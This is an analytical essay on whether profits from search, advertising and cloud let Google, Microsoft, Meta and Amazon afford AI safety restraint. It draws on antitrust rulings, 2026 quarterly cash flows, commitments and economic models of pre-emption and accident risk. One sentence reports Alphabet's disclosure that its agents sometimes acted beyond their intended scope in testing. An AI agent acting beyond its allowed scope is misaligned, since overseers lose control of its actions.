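# Search, advertising and cloud profits and AI restraint at Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon

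## What would it mean for search, advertising and cloud profits to pay for AI restraint?

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are American technology companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and fund it largely with money from older businesses. Google makes most of its money from advertising, especially the text advertisements shown with search results. Meta sells advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Microsoft sells business software and runs Azure, a cloud computing service that rents out computing power over the internet. Amazon is best known as a retailer, but its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, earns most of its profit. Below, a firm's "core business" means the established business that earns most of its profit.

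Each firm also has an AI division, which develops the firm's own models: Google DeepMind, Microsoft AI, Meta Superintelligence Labs and, at Amazon, the group that makes the Nova models. The natural comparison is with standalone labs, AI developers that have no parent company and depend on AI revenue and outside investment. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The two groups are not fully separate, because Google and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic and Microsoft owns a stake in OpenAI.

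People who worry about the dangers of advanced AI disagree about how profits from search, advertising and cloud affect a company's conduct. Some think a company that lives on search advertising can afford to spend on safety, or to hold a model back, because it doesn't need the AI revenue to survive. Others think the company has reason to hurry precisely because of its core business, which AI could take away or make much larger.

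### Cross-subsidy, loosely and strictly

In the loose sense, a firm cross-subsidises an activity when it pays for it with profits from another of its activities. Google does this if its search advertising profits cover the salaries of safety researchers at Google DeepMind. This loose definition is exact enough for most of the argument about AI restraint.

Economists use a stricter test. A product receives a cross-subsidy only if the firm prices it below its incremental cost, which is the cost the firm would avoid by dropping the product and keeping everything else. AI therefore receives a subsidy if it brings in less revenue than the firm would save by dropping AI and keeping its core business. Costs that the firm would bear anyway, such as its headquarters, don't count.

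This test is hard to apply to AI. The same data centre can train a model, rank advertisements and serve cloud customers, so someone has to judge which costs would disappear without the AI division. Much of the product also has no separate price. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology firms, described in 2025 how Google was building its Gemini model into search and Microsoft was pushing its Copilot assistant through its business software. Any revenue from such features appears as advertising or software revenue. Companies also pay for training long before they make sales, so an early loss may be ordinary investment.

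The biggest difficulty is estimating what would have happened to the core business without AI. Suppose a firm's AI adds $30 billion a year to its costs and earns $10 billion in subscriptions. The core business then appears to subsidize AI by $20 billion. But if the firm would have lost $25 billion of advertising income to rival chatbots without its own AI, that income counts as a return on AI too, which brings the total to $35 billion, $5 billion more than AI costs. The firm's spending is the same in both calculations, but in the second the core business isn't subsidizing AI, and a manager who believes that calculation will find a six-month delay much harder to accept.

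### Four kinds of restraint

Restraint here means accepting a cost for the sake of safety. It doesn't include holding back a chatbot because its answers would leave no room for advertisements, or postponing a launch because the product doesn't work yet. A firm can have several motives at once, and outsiders often cannot tell which one decided the matter.

A firm can show restraint by spending on safety researchers, outside testers and the computing time their experiments use. It can delay a finished model or limit its release, for instance by offering it to only a few customers or removing some of its functions. It can also pause training, so that the next model arrives later or not at all, or give up a product permanently.

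Safety work costs money, and a richer parent company can fund more of it by ordering more chips and outbidding others for staff. It still faces limits, because chips running safety experiments are not training the next model, and good researchers are scarce at any salary.

A delay costs the firm comparatively little cash, since it has already paid for the model, but the firm loses market position as users get used to a rival's product and other companies build on it. Google's history shows how such a lead can reinforce itself. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies in the Google search case, recounted how Google paid billions to be the default search engine in browsers and on phones. Those contracts kept rivals from gathering the queries and user data they needed to compete, while Google used its own data to improve its search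 product. A firm that enters such a market late faces a competitor with more users and, because of them, a better product.

It is less certain that chatbots work the same way. Default contracts, not data alone, locked up the search market. But the payments give some idea of what position is worth to a large firm.

A firm that pauses training still has to pay some bills for its idle data centres, and it may lose market position later, when the missing model would have come out. A firm that gives up a product loses that whole market to whoever is willing to serve it. Money can soften these losses. A rich firm that ships late can cut its prices or pay for prominent placement, though it can't be sure this will bring users back.

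"Slack" therefore describes what restraint requires better than "wealth" does, because it covers both the money and the time that a firm can spend without endangering its survival or market position. A firm can have an enormous amount of money but very little time if a rival is three months behind. The four companies' accounts show how much money they have left after paying for their data centres.

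### How much of this is monopoly profit?

Monopoly profit, which economists also call rent, is profit above the level that effective competition would allow. High profits do not prove that a firm is earning rent, because they may come from lower costs, a better product or a risky past investment that succeeded. Commentators often call all four companies monopolies, but courts have applied the term more selectively.

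The clearest finding concerns Google search. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal district court in Washington, held that Google had broken the law to maintain its monopoly. He also found that it charged more than a competitive price for general search text ads, which resemble ordinary search results. The Justice Department's courtroom slides, *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, quote his conclusion that this conduct "allowed Google to earn monopoly profits". The finding covers those text ads, not everything Google sells, and it is not final. Google argued to the appeals court in October 2026 that it had earned its dominance (Koenig, 2026, *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*). The court will hear the appeal in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

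A second federal judge, Leonie Brinkema in Virginia, ruled against Google in April 2025 over advertising technology, the software that sells advertising space on other companies' websites. She found unlawful monopolies in publisher ad servers, which websites use to manage their advertising space, and in ad exchanges, which auction it. She rejected the government's claim about a third market, advertiser networks. She ruled on remedies in September 2026, and the National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* gives a rare indication of how large the rent may be. Google's exchange takes 20 percent of each sale. An expert for the government's side estimated that this would fall to about 16.6 percent, in line with rivals, if one set of pricing rules ended. On that estimate, about a sixth of the fee came from restricted competition. Little can be inferred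 from this about Google as a whole, because it is one side's estimate and concerns a fee, not a profit. In November 2026 the parties were still working through the final judgment, and Google had indicated that it would appeal the liability finding, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*.

In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition authority. The FTC had accused Meta of holding a monopoly in "personal social networking" and of protecting it by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) states that "Meta holds no monopoly in the relevant market". Posts from friends now take up only 17 percent of the time Americans spend on Facebook and 7 percent of the time they spend on Instagram. Most of the rest goes to videos from strangers,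 which TikTok and YouTube also offer, so Boasberg counted both as competitors. He considered Meta's profits as possible direct evidence of monopoly power but still ruled for the company. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the ruling depended on whether Meta holds a monopoly today, not on whether it held one when it bought the two apps. The FTC's appeal is due for argument in January 2027.

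The FTC's monopoly case against Amazon, which accuses the company of creating an artificial floor under online retail prices, has not been decided. In October 2026 the judge refused to postpone the trial, leaving the start date in late March 2027 (Koenig, 2026, *Amazon Can't Push Back FTC Antitrust Trial*). By December the two sides were arguing over which claims the trial should cover (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Says Amazon Can't Cut Delivery From Antitrust Trial*). Even a complete victory for the FTC would concern the retail business, and most of Amazon's profit comes from the cloud. A separate FTC lawsuit accuses Amazon of manipulating its advertising auctions (Mon, 2026, *How FTC's $20B Amazon Suit May Shake Up Ad Enforcement*).

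The word "monopoly" is hardest to justify in cloud computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead the market, and the AI Now Institute argues that their control of computing power puts them in the best position to profit from AI whichever models succeed. But none of the American cases above alleges a cloud monopoly. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had significant market power in cloud services, which is a milder finding than monopoly. Microsoft lost a monopoly case in 2001, but that was about Windows on personal computers.

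"Monopoly profit" is a fair description of part of Google's income, unless the appeals succeed. A court has rejected the claim that Meta has a monopoly, and nobody has established that the cloud businesses have one. "Core profit" is therefore the safer term for the four companies together. Changing the term does little to weaken the cushion argument, since companies can pay safety researchers from competitive profits as well as from monopoly rents.

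A monopoly does let a firm move more slowly. Judge Mehta found that Google's contracts let it remain the default "without fear of being displaced". But that protection covered search, and in the remedies proceedings Google told the same court that generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, is highly competitive. Google had an interest in arguing this because it wanted lighter remedies, but if the argument is right, Google is spending profits from its search monopoly in a market where it has no such protection.

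### Two claims that evidence could refute

Both views are easy to hold as long as they stay vague. A rich firm that funds a safety team seems to confirm one of them, and a rich firm that launches a chatbot seems to confirm the other. They need a more definite form:

The slack claim is that an AI division with a highly profitable parent will accept higher costs for safety than a standalone lab with similar technology and the same rivals, because the parent can survive without AI revenue.

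The defence claim is that the more core profit a firm stands to lose or gain through AI, the faster it will train and release models, even when it has plenty of cash.

The claim that core profits give AI divisions slack for restraint would look doubtful if divisions with rich parent companies tested their models no more thoroughly than standalone labs do and delayed them no more often. It would also be weaker if a firm with ample cash cut its testing short after a rival's launch. An intermediate result would be that rich parents spend more on safety but never delay a release for it. Core profits would then be paying for the one kind of restraint that mostly costs money.

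The strongest evidence against the defence claim would be a firm that held back a model for months for safety reasons while a rival sold a comparable one and visibly drew customers from the firm's core business. Evidence that firms with little core profit at stake raced just as hard as firms with a great deal would also count against it. Some other motive would then have to explain the hurry, such as the fear of missing out to which the AI Now Institute attributes much of the AI market.

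Much of the available evidence does little to distinguish between the claims. Heavy spending on data centres shows that a firm has money and wants to win, which both sides already accept. The Institute's point that large firms can absorb short-term losses on AI could support either side, because the money that would cover the cost of a delay could also cover the cost of a rushed launch. Restraint is also weak evidence when no competitor offers a similar product, because a firm that holds back a risky product may be careful, or it may just see no reason to disturb a profitable business.

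Changes over time are more useful, and the search case records one. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, no witness at Google's 2023 liability trial testified that generative AI products posed a near-term threat to search engines. The first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing put that threat at the centre of the case, although the court judged that chatbots were "not yet close to replacing" search engines. If the defence claim is right, Google should have become more hurried as the threat became plain, whereas the slack claim predicts no such change while advertising money kept coming in.

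## How much cash is left after AI spending?

Between July and September 2026, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, each spent more cash than their businesses brought in. Only Microsoft had cash left over. All four still reported large profits for the same three months, which is possible because profit and cash flow are calculated differently.

Operating income is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest, tax and investment gains. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, which for these firms now means mostly data centres and the chips inside them. Free cash flow is the cash that operations bring in, minus capital expenditure. When a firm is building quickly, free cash flow initially falls more than profit, because accountants spread the cost of a machine over its working life. If Google buys a server for $60,000 and expects to use it for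 six years, $60,000 leaves the bank at once but only $10,000 comes off the first year's profit.

The figures for the quarter to 30 September 2026, in billions of dollars:

| Company | Operating income | By segment | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 40.6 | Google Services 39.2, Google Cloud 11.1, everything else −9.7 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
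| Amazon | 28.1 | Amazon Web Services 17.8, North America 8.7, International 1.6 | 42.4 | 75.9 | −33.5 |
| Meta | 13.0 | – | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | 45.9 | – | – | – | +18.6 |

The table shows operating income for Meta and Microsoft as whole companies, and it shows Microsoft's free cash flow but not its two components. Most of the Alphabet figures come from *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026), and the cloud profit comes from *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (Asianet Newsable, 2026). "Everything else" is the total minus the two profitable segments. Operating income for the other three firms comes from their own releases (Amazon, 2026; Meta, 2026; Microsoft, *FY27 Q1*).

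Amazon publishes free cash flow for twelve months at a time, and its much-quoted figure of minus $42.4 billion covers the year to September. The figure for the latest quarter alone, an outflow of $33.5 billion, comes from Freedom Bunker's *Amazon Craters As Cash Burn Explodes, Weak Guide* (2026), a repost of a hostile market commentary and too weak a source to rely on alone. Amazon's own numbers support it. In its release for the previous quarter, Amazon (2026) put the twelve-month outflow at $7.6 billion, so the total worsened by $34.8 billion in three months. That change equals the new quarter's free cash flow minus that of the same quarter in 2025, which dropped out of the total. An outflow of $33.5 billion fits if Amazon's free cash flow was about $1.3 billion in the September quarter of 2025.

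Two of the other figures understate the underlying business. Meta's operating income would have been $22.9 billion without a $9.9 billion charge for an agreement with 52 attorneys general over teenagers' mental health. Alphabet paid $5.2 billion for an old European fine, as IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026) reported, and put $3.2 billion into inventory. Without those two items, its cash flow would have come close to breaking even.

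On its present plans, Alphabet's cash from operations won't stay close to its capital spending for long. The company expects to spend between $195 billion and $205 billion on capital projects in 2026, which leaves $63 billion to $73 billion to spend in the last quarter. Cash from operations would have to rise by about half to cover even $63 billion.

### How the surplus shrank

Amazon's accounts show the change since 2024 most clearly. The table, in billions of dollars, combines figures from its latest release and the one from a year earlier, Amazon (2025). Capital expenditure is the difference between the other two rows.

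| Year to September | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 112.7 | 130.7 | 168.3 |
| Capital expenditure | 65.0 | 115.9 | 210.7 |
| Free cash flow | 47.7 | 14.8 | −42.4 |

Amazon's operations brought in almost 50% more cash in 2026 than in 2024, but its surplus disappeared because it more than tripled its capital spending. Amazon attributes the latest spending increase mainly to AI.

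Alphabet's twelve-month free cash flow also fell, a little later. It dropped 73 percent in a year to $19.7 billion, which implies about $73 billion the year before. The April to June quarter of 2026 was its first with negative free cash flow in 22 years as a public company, according to ServerNews' *Alphabet не оправдала ожиданий инвесторов по выручке и прибыли* (2026).

Heavy spending alone doesn't show whether the slack claim or the defence claim is right, and a firm that wanted its surplus back could still build fewer data centres. But three of the four companies now have much less of the spare cash that people had in mind in 2024.

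### Where the accounts put the cost of AI

None of the four has a segment called "AI", so the cost turns up in different places.

Of the four companies, Alphabet comes closest to showing what it spends on developing AI models. It has three segments: Google Services, which includes search and YouTube; Google Cloud; and Other Bets, which includes the Waymo robotaxi business. It reports the cost of developing its general AI models outside these segments, in a line called "Alphabet-level activities" that also includes corporate expenses such as finance and legal work.

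Other Bets and Alphabet-level activities together lost about $9.7 billion in the quarter, roughly a quarter of what Google Services earned. This loss is a poor measure of how much search subsidizes AI. It overstates the subsidy by including robotaxis and legal costs, and understates it by leaving out the cost of answering search users' questions with Gemini, which falls on Google Services, and the cost of serving cloud customers, which falls on Google Cloud.

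Meta reports its results in two segments. Family of Apps covers Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, along with most of the cost of Meta Superintelligence Labs. Reality Labs makes headsets and glasses. Investors can therefore see that Meta expects to lose $18 billion to $19 billion on Reality Labs in 2026, but not what it loses on its AI division. Meta expects the Reality Labs loss to fall to around $15 billion in 2027 as it moves investment to other priorities, "primarily AI". The spending it moves to AI will be reported mainly in Family of Apps, where advertising profits will hide more of Meta's losses.

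Microsoft used to report Azure and its office software in separate segments. It now has only two segments. "Agents and Infra" includes both Azure and Microsoft 365 and brought in $76.8 billion of the quarter's $92.3 billion revenue. "Devices and Consumer" includes Windows, Xbox, and search and advertising. If Microsoft used profits from office software to develop AI for Azure, both the profits and the spending would fall within "Agents and Infra".

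Some of Microsoft's AI cost has also fallen outside operating income. Its investments in OpenAI reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the July to September quarter of 2025, but increased it by $0.2 billion a year later.

At Amazon, most AI spending belongs to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which made a profit of $17.8 billion after its share of the cost. AWS rents out chips and sells access to other developers' models, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of Amazon's $75.9 billion in capital expenditure is therefore ordinary investment in equipment for a core business that already has customers, so the full figure overstates how much the core business gave to AI.

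### Why no outsider can calculate the subsidy

An outsider would first have to know how Alphabet's AI division, search and cloud customers share its machines. S&P Global (2026) reported that about 60 percent of Alphabet's planned capital spending goes on servers and the rest on data centres and networking equipment, but that split doesn't show who uses the equipment.

Even a complete log of every chip's use wouldn't settle how much to charge the AI division for it. Suppose, for illustration, that Google DeepMind uses machines that cost Alphabet $4 billion a quarter to own and run, and that cloud customers would have paid $6 billion for them. Alphabet could charge the division the $4 billion it spends or the $6 billion in revenue it gives up. Both figures are defensible, but the second is closer to what a manager should care about when chips are scarce.

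The estimate would still depend on how much core income the firm would have lost without AI. The segment figures also don't separate safety research from other research. A safety researcher's salary and a chip engineer's salary can be reported on the same line, so readers can't tell from them whether a firm has raised or cut its spending on safety.

### Who pays for the difference?

Alphabet had a cash shortfall of $9.1 billion in the quarter but raised $41.1 billion by selling $28.7 billion of debt and $12.4 billion of new shares. It bought back no stock. Its long-term debt reached $125.1 billion, up from $21.6 billion a year earlier, ServerNews reported.

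Amazon took on $48.1 billion of new long-term debt in the same quarter, according to Freedom Bunker. Meta is creating a new class of non-voting shares, which it can sell without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control. Its board cited both raising capital and keeping him in charge as reasons. Microsoft still returned $10.2 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks, and had $8.4 billion of free cash flow left over. It also lowered its annual capital spending plan from $175 billion to $170 billion, while Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 than in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon slides on light Q4 sales estimates, high cash burn* (2026).

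The claim that these companies have financial slack depends on a contrast with standalone labs, which raising outside money weakens but doesn't remove. Alphabet can repay lenders from a search business that earns money whether or not the next Gemini model succeeds, and a standalone lab has no such business. Alphabet also held $265.1 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of September. El Espectador's *Alphabet alerta sobre riesgos de la IA mientras aumentan sus compromisos financieros* reported that $75.2 billion of this is in shares of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, which Alphabet cannot yet sell freely. The remaining $190 billion would still cover a gap of $9.1 billion every quarter for five years.

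The firms' stakes in other AI companies make their profits look larger and less steady than the cash they bring in. Alphabet's private holdings, mainly a stake that Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, gained $77.4 billion in value between April and June 2026. In the following quarter they gained only about $3 billion, and Alphabet recorded an overall loss of $8.7 billion on its shareholdings, partly because SpaceX lost value. Amazon recorded $53.4 billion of other income in the April to June quarter, mostly from its stake in Anthropic, which helped lift its net income to $62.6 billion. None of these gains came from customers, and they become cash only when the owner sells. A very large holder that sold quickly would probably push the price down.

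Alphabet's stake in Anthropic gives it an unusual kind of slack. If Google held back a model and lost customers to Anthropic, Alphabet would recover part of the loss as a shareholder. The stake would not protect Alphabet from an industry-wide slowdown, and may even give it a reason not to want one, because Anthropic's value would probably fall too.

### More than a trillion dollars of promises

Free cash flow counts only bills that a company has already paid. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's quarterly filing also listed $924.4 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September. These are contracts to buy chips, servers, electricity, video rights and other things over the coming years. The total was $811 billion in June, including nearly $500 billion added since March, according to The Next Web's *Alphabet locked in $811 billion of future spending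 on AI infrastructure* (2026).

Alphabet's operations generated about $180 billion in cash over the twelve months to September. At that rate, its purchase commitments equal a little more than five years of cash from operations, not counting projects it has not yet agreed to. About $200.7 billion of the June total was short-term, which normally means due within a year, and this exceeds a year's cash from operations. Alphabet can meet these short-term commitments if the business keeps growing or investors keep lending, and some of the purchases will go straight into products for paying customers.

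Leases add another $130.5 billion. These are for data centres and energy that Alphabet has agreed to rent but hasn't started using.

Alphabet has also promised $98.5 billion that it will owe only under certain conditions. The largest part is backstops on other companies' data centres. Lenders don't fully trust some of the tenants that developers want to build for, so Alphabet promises to pay the rent if the tenant fails, and would then take over the building. *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026) reports $48 billion of signed backstops, up from $16.9 billion in December 2025, and another $27.7 billion promised but not yet signed. A further $16.2 billion covers partners' purchases of power equipment, and Alphabet could owe up to $6.6 billion to buy back AI chip systems that customers are entitled to return.

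These guarantees cost Alphabet little as long as the tenants pay. But tenants would be most likely to fail when demand for AI computing drops, which is also when Alphabet would have the least use for their buildings. A long, industry-wide pause in AI development could cause such a drop.

Meta's commitments exceed $800 billion, according to Capital's *Giganții tehnologici au angajat peste 3.000 de miliarde de dolari*, which drew on Bloomberg's analysis of company filings. Just under half is for data centre leases that have not begun, some lasting 30 years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the software company Oracle together have commitments of about $3.2 trillion. The firms' figures are hard to compare because Alphabet and Amazon include content licences, Meta includes parts for consumer hardware, and the payments are spread over very different periods.

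### What would restraint cost Alphabet?

A new safety programme costing $1 billion a year would take 0.6 percent of Alphabet's operating income, which at the current rate is about $162 billion a year. Alphabet spends that much on capital projects in less than two days. If half the money went on staff at an assumed $1 million each per year, the programme would employ 500 researchers and have $500 million a year left for their experiments.

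The cost of a pause in training is harder to estimate. Alphabet's depreciation for the quarter, the part of past equipment spending that it charged against profit, was $8.4 billion. This estimate assumes that the machines for training new models account for a fifth of that, about $1.7 billion, and that the staff who work with them cost another $0.5 billion. If Alphabet switched off those machines for three months and kept the staff, it would bear about $2.2 billion in costs and get nothing in return. That is more than the safety programme would cost over two years, but only about 5 percent of the quarter's operating income. Alphabet would have paid almost all of it even without a pause, so its cash position would hardly change.

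During a pause in training, Alphabet could use the idle chips for other work or rent them to customers. Google Cloud had $560.8 billion of signed contracts waiting for delivery in September. S&P Global reported in July that Alphabet was so short of capacity that it was renting more expensive capacity from other cloud companies. Alphabet could replace some of that rented capacity with its own chips. If it rented the chips to customers instead, machines that cost $1.7 billion would bring in roughly $2.6 billion in revenue at Google Cloud's operating margin of about 36 percent. Reported profit might therefore rise during the pause. This reasoning relies on the accounts and on invented shares, not on a result that Alphabet has reported.

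The gain would be smaller because engineers design large training clusters for thousands of chips to work on one job, and many customers need something different. A short pause would reduce it further, since a customer who wants computing power for three years has little use for a cluster that Google DeepMind wants back in three months. Advance notice would help, so a planned pause would probably earn more than an emergency stop after a worrying test result.

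The more basic objection is that Alphabet can already rent these chips out but prefers to train models with them, so its managers must think training is worth more than the rent. By their estimate, a pause would cost Alphabet something even if it rented out every chip, because the rent would offset only part of the loss. They may be wrong about what training is worth, especially if they are mostly worried about what a rival is doing.

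Thomas Monteiro, an analyst quoted by ServerNews, argued that Alphabet now earns more by selling AI capacity to its competitors than by using it itself. But renting out the chips might defeat the purpose of the pause. If a rival lab trained its own model on the idle machines, Alphabet would be paid for them, but the world's most advanced models would arrive at about the same time as they would have without the pause.

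Withholding a finished model is also different, because the training is done and the machines are available for other work. Alphabet has some reason to consider this possibility. In October 2026 it disclosed for the first time that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had sometimes acted beyond their intended scope in testing. At the time, it was preparing to put agents into the Gemini app, which has a billion users.

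The cost of withholding a model depends almost entirely on how customers respond. Google Services had revenue of $96.3 billion in the quarter. Suppose a three-month delay costs it 1 percent of that revenue. If users return as soon as the model comes out, the loss is about $1 billion. If they stay away for three years, the loss is nearly $12 billion. Nobody at Alphabet could know which would happen when deciding whether to delay, so the company could not set a limit on the loss in advance, as it can with a safety programme's budget.

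### What the firms can still afford

All four companies can pay for safety research and testing out of current profits. A $1 billion programme would take about 0.5 percent of Microsoft's annualised operating income, 0.9 percent of Amazon's and 1.1 percent of Meta's, excluding its legal charge. Three of the firms would technically have to borrow the money because they have no free cash flow, but the amount is tiny compared with what they already borrow. A firm that cuts safety staff or rushes its tests can't plausibly blame a lack of money.

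Holding a model back for a few weeks or months would not put the companies' survival in doubt, and neither would a short pause in training. The cloud companies have an advantage in a pause because they can offer spare chips to customers. Meta has less of a market for them. It says its capacity gives it the flexibility to move resources between model training, the core business and new products, so it could use idle training machines for advertising. Meta also signed a new agreement with AWS during the quarter, and a pause might let it rent less outside capacity.

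Restraint is harder for the firms when it lowers the total demand for computing power. They have promised to pay for chips, electricity and buildings, and they owe the same amount whether the machines train a frontier model, answer search queries or run a bank's software. Alphabet could meet every contract without training a more dangerous model, as long as somebody paid to use the machines. But if it gave up a popular AI product, or stopped offering its most capable models to business customers, it would have to find other uses for the capacity it ordered for those customers.

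This weakens the slack claim's premise that a rich parent does not need AI revenue. At the current rate, Google Services earns about $157 billion a year before tax, less than Alphabet's short-term commitments in June. Alphabet can survive on search without AI revenue, but search can't comfortably pay for everything Alphabet has ordered. The strain would be greatest if the whole industry stopped training at once, because each firm would have spare machines to rent out and the other labs would not be looking for any.

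## When does an established firm hold back a new technology?

The accounts of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon show that they could afford a delay. Whether a profitable firm wants to delay depends on how the new product would affect its existing profits and on who else might launch it. Economists have argued about this since 1962, mostly in relation to patents and factory costs. They usually consider an established firm's slowness a loss to society because customers wait longer for something better, but it might be welcome when the technology is dangerous.

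In an invented example, an established firm earns 100 from an old product. If it also sells a new product and has no rival, it earns 120 from the two together. If a rival launches the new product instead, the firm earns 40 and the rival earns 60.

### The replacement effect

If the firm expects no rival, launching the new product raises its profit from 100 to 120, a gain of only 20, because most buyers would otherwise have bought its old product. A newcomer has no old product to lose and would gain 60. Economists call this difference the replacement effect, because the established firm's new product displaces profits it already has.

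Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, worked this out for an invention that makes a product cheaper to produce. He compared two industries. In one, a monopolist is the only firm that can invent. In the other, competing firms make no profit beyond their costs, and an inventor charges them a royalty. Let P be the monopolist's profit before the invention and P′ its profit afterwards. The monopolist gains P′ − P. If the invention cuts costs far enough, the inventor can set a royalty that pushes the industry's price up to the level a monopolist would choose, and can collect the whole of P′. The two incentives then differ by P, the old profit. With the example's profits, the monopolist would gain 20 and the inventor 120. (The newcomer in the example gets only 60 because it has to compete with the old product.)

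With a smaller invention, the inventor can't charge a royalty higher than the cost saving, because firms would go back to the old method. The inventor then earns the cost saving on every unit the industry sells. A monopolist charges more and sells fewer units, so it makes the saving on fewer units, and Arrow proved that its gain is smaller in this case too. As the size of the invention increases, the gap between the two incentives grows in money terms until it reaches P, but shrinks as a proportion.

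All this assumes that only the monopolist can invent. Arrow explicitly classed a temporary monopoly, which newcomers can still attack with their own innovations, as closer to competition. Google's search business looks more like that case now that other firms can challenge it with chatbots.

### Pre-emption

Now suppose that a rival is certain to launch unless the firm launches first, and that launching first keeps the rival out. The firm earns 120 if it launches and 40 if it doesn't. It therefore gains 80 by launching, four times as much as before, although none of the profits in the example have changed.

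Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument about patents in 1982. If the two firms bid for the patent on the new product, the newcomer would pay up to 60 and the established firm up to 80, so the established firm would win. It would bid more because one firm selling both products earns 120, while two competitors earn only 100 between them. In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, Reinganum (1984) summarised the result as the established firm patenting pre-emptively and the industry tending to remain a monopoly under the same firm. On Gilbert and Newbery's account, this can happen even if the monopolist is worse at research than its rivals.

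Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that Gilbert and Newbery had implicitly assumed that patents can't be resold. If they can be, a newcomer that is better at research always wins the patent race. In the example, it could sell the patent to the established firm for any price between 60 and 80, and both would be better off. The large AI firms' stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic only partly resemble such a sale, because a minority stake doesn't let Google decide when Anthropic releases a model.

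The owner of a patent can shut rivals out without releasing the invention. No AI firm holds a patent that prevents others from building chatbots, so a firm that wants to pre-empt its rivals has to train and release models rather than hold them back.

### When nobody knows who will succeed

In Gilbert and Newbery's model, research is deterministic, so a given effort produces a known result by a known date. Even a tiny advantage is then decisive. According to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, the leader in such a model can behave like a monopolist and still keep its rival out. Presumably it could also be careful without letting the rival in.

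Research is rarely so predictable. When Reinganum added uncertainty to the model, she reached the opposite conclusion, that the established firm invests less than the challenger and wins the patent less than half the time. The intuition is that the established firm keeps earning its old profit until someone succeeds, so spending more on research may only end that profit sooner. A newcomer earns nothing until it succeeds, so it has no such reason to wait.

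The example illustrates a cruder version of the same point. Let p be the probability that a rival launches if the firm holds back. Holding back earns the firm 100 − 60p on average and launching earns it 120, a gain of 20 + 60p. That is more than the newcomer's gain of 60 only if p is above two-thirds. The comparison is less favourable to the established firm if the new product would make the old one worthless. A rival would then take the whole 120, and the firm's gain from launching would be 20 + 100p, which is less than the newcomer's 120 unless the rival is certain to launch.

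Reinganum's result compares an established firm with a newcomer. The established firm can have a weaker incentive to launch than the newcomer and still have a strong one. At p = 0.5, it gains 50 by launching, while the newcomer gains 60. Without a rival, the established firm would gain only 20. A company with large core profits could therefore be slower than a standalone lab, as the slack claim predicts, but much faster than it was before the lab appeared, as the defence claim predicts.

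### Adding the risk of an accident

Suppose that a firm which launches in haste runs a probability q of an accident that wipes out its whole profit, old and new. Launching now earns 120 × (1 − q) on average, and holding back still earns 100 − 60p. Holding back pays only if

q > (20 + 60p) / 120

With no rival, the firm should hold back if the risk of an accident is above 17 percent. The threshold rises to 42 percent if a rival has an even chance of launching, and to 67 percent if the rival is certain to launch. A firm that puts the risk at 30 percent would wait if it had no rival, but with the same product and profits it would launch if it thought a rival had an even chance of doing so.

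The percentages come from made-up profits, so only their order matters. Still, the replacement effect would not stop the firm from taking a 15 percent chance of ruin even when it has no rival, which is a strikingly high risk. Real boards are probably more cautious, since the formula treats a gamble as equal to its average result.

A newcomer with nothing to lose earns 60 × (1 − q) by launching and zero by waiting, so it launches unless disaster is certain. The established firm is more careful because it has 100 in future profits to lose, which economists who study banks call franchise value. This calculation does not include the firm's ability to pay for safety research. Unlike this newcomer, OpenAI and Anthropic have something to lose, because an accident could destroy the value of their shares and their future sales.

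The firm also has to guess p. Executives who wrongly believe they are in a close race will accept the 67 percent threshold when the correct one is 17 percent.

### Changing the assumptions

The thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. Each row below the first changes one assumption and gives the accident risk above which the firm should hold back. "Never" means no level of risk would justify holding back.

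| Assumption | No rival | Even chance of a rival | Certain rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 17% | 42% | 67% |
| A delay makes the product safe | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| The firm can respond late and recover to 70 | 17% | 29% | 42% |
| Launching does not keep the rival out | 17% | 18% | 20% |
| An accident costs only half the profit | 33% | 83% | Never |
| The firm also pays 300 for harm to others | 5% | 12% | 19% |
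| A rival's accident ruins both firms | 17% | 50% | Never |
| The new product adds to the old one's sales | 38% | 34% | 31% |

In the original example, a firm that holds back gives up the new product for good, whereas AI firms more often postpone a launch. If waiting makes the product safe and no rival appears, the firm gets its 120 slightly later, so almost any risk justifies a short wait. If a rival is certain to appear, delaying is no better than giving up, because the rival will have the market by the time the firm is ready.

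However, *Disruptive Timing*, a theoretical paper on contests between newcomers and established firms, describes conditions under which an established firm can give a rival a head start, eventually respond and survive. It suggests that this happens far more often than the original theory of disruptive innovation implied. If the firm in the example can recover to 70 after a late start, it should hold back from a certain rival at 42 percent instead of 67. A large cash reserve could pay for the recovery and so let the firm be patient. The paper also describes newcomers that time their entry, early or late, to make a response harder to justify.

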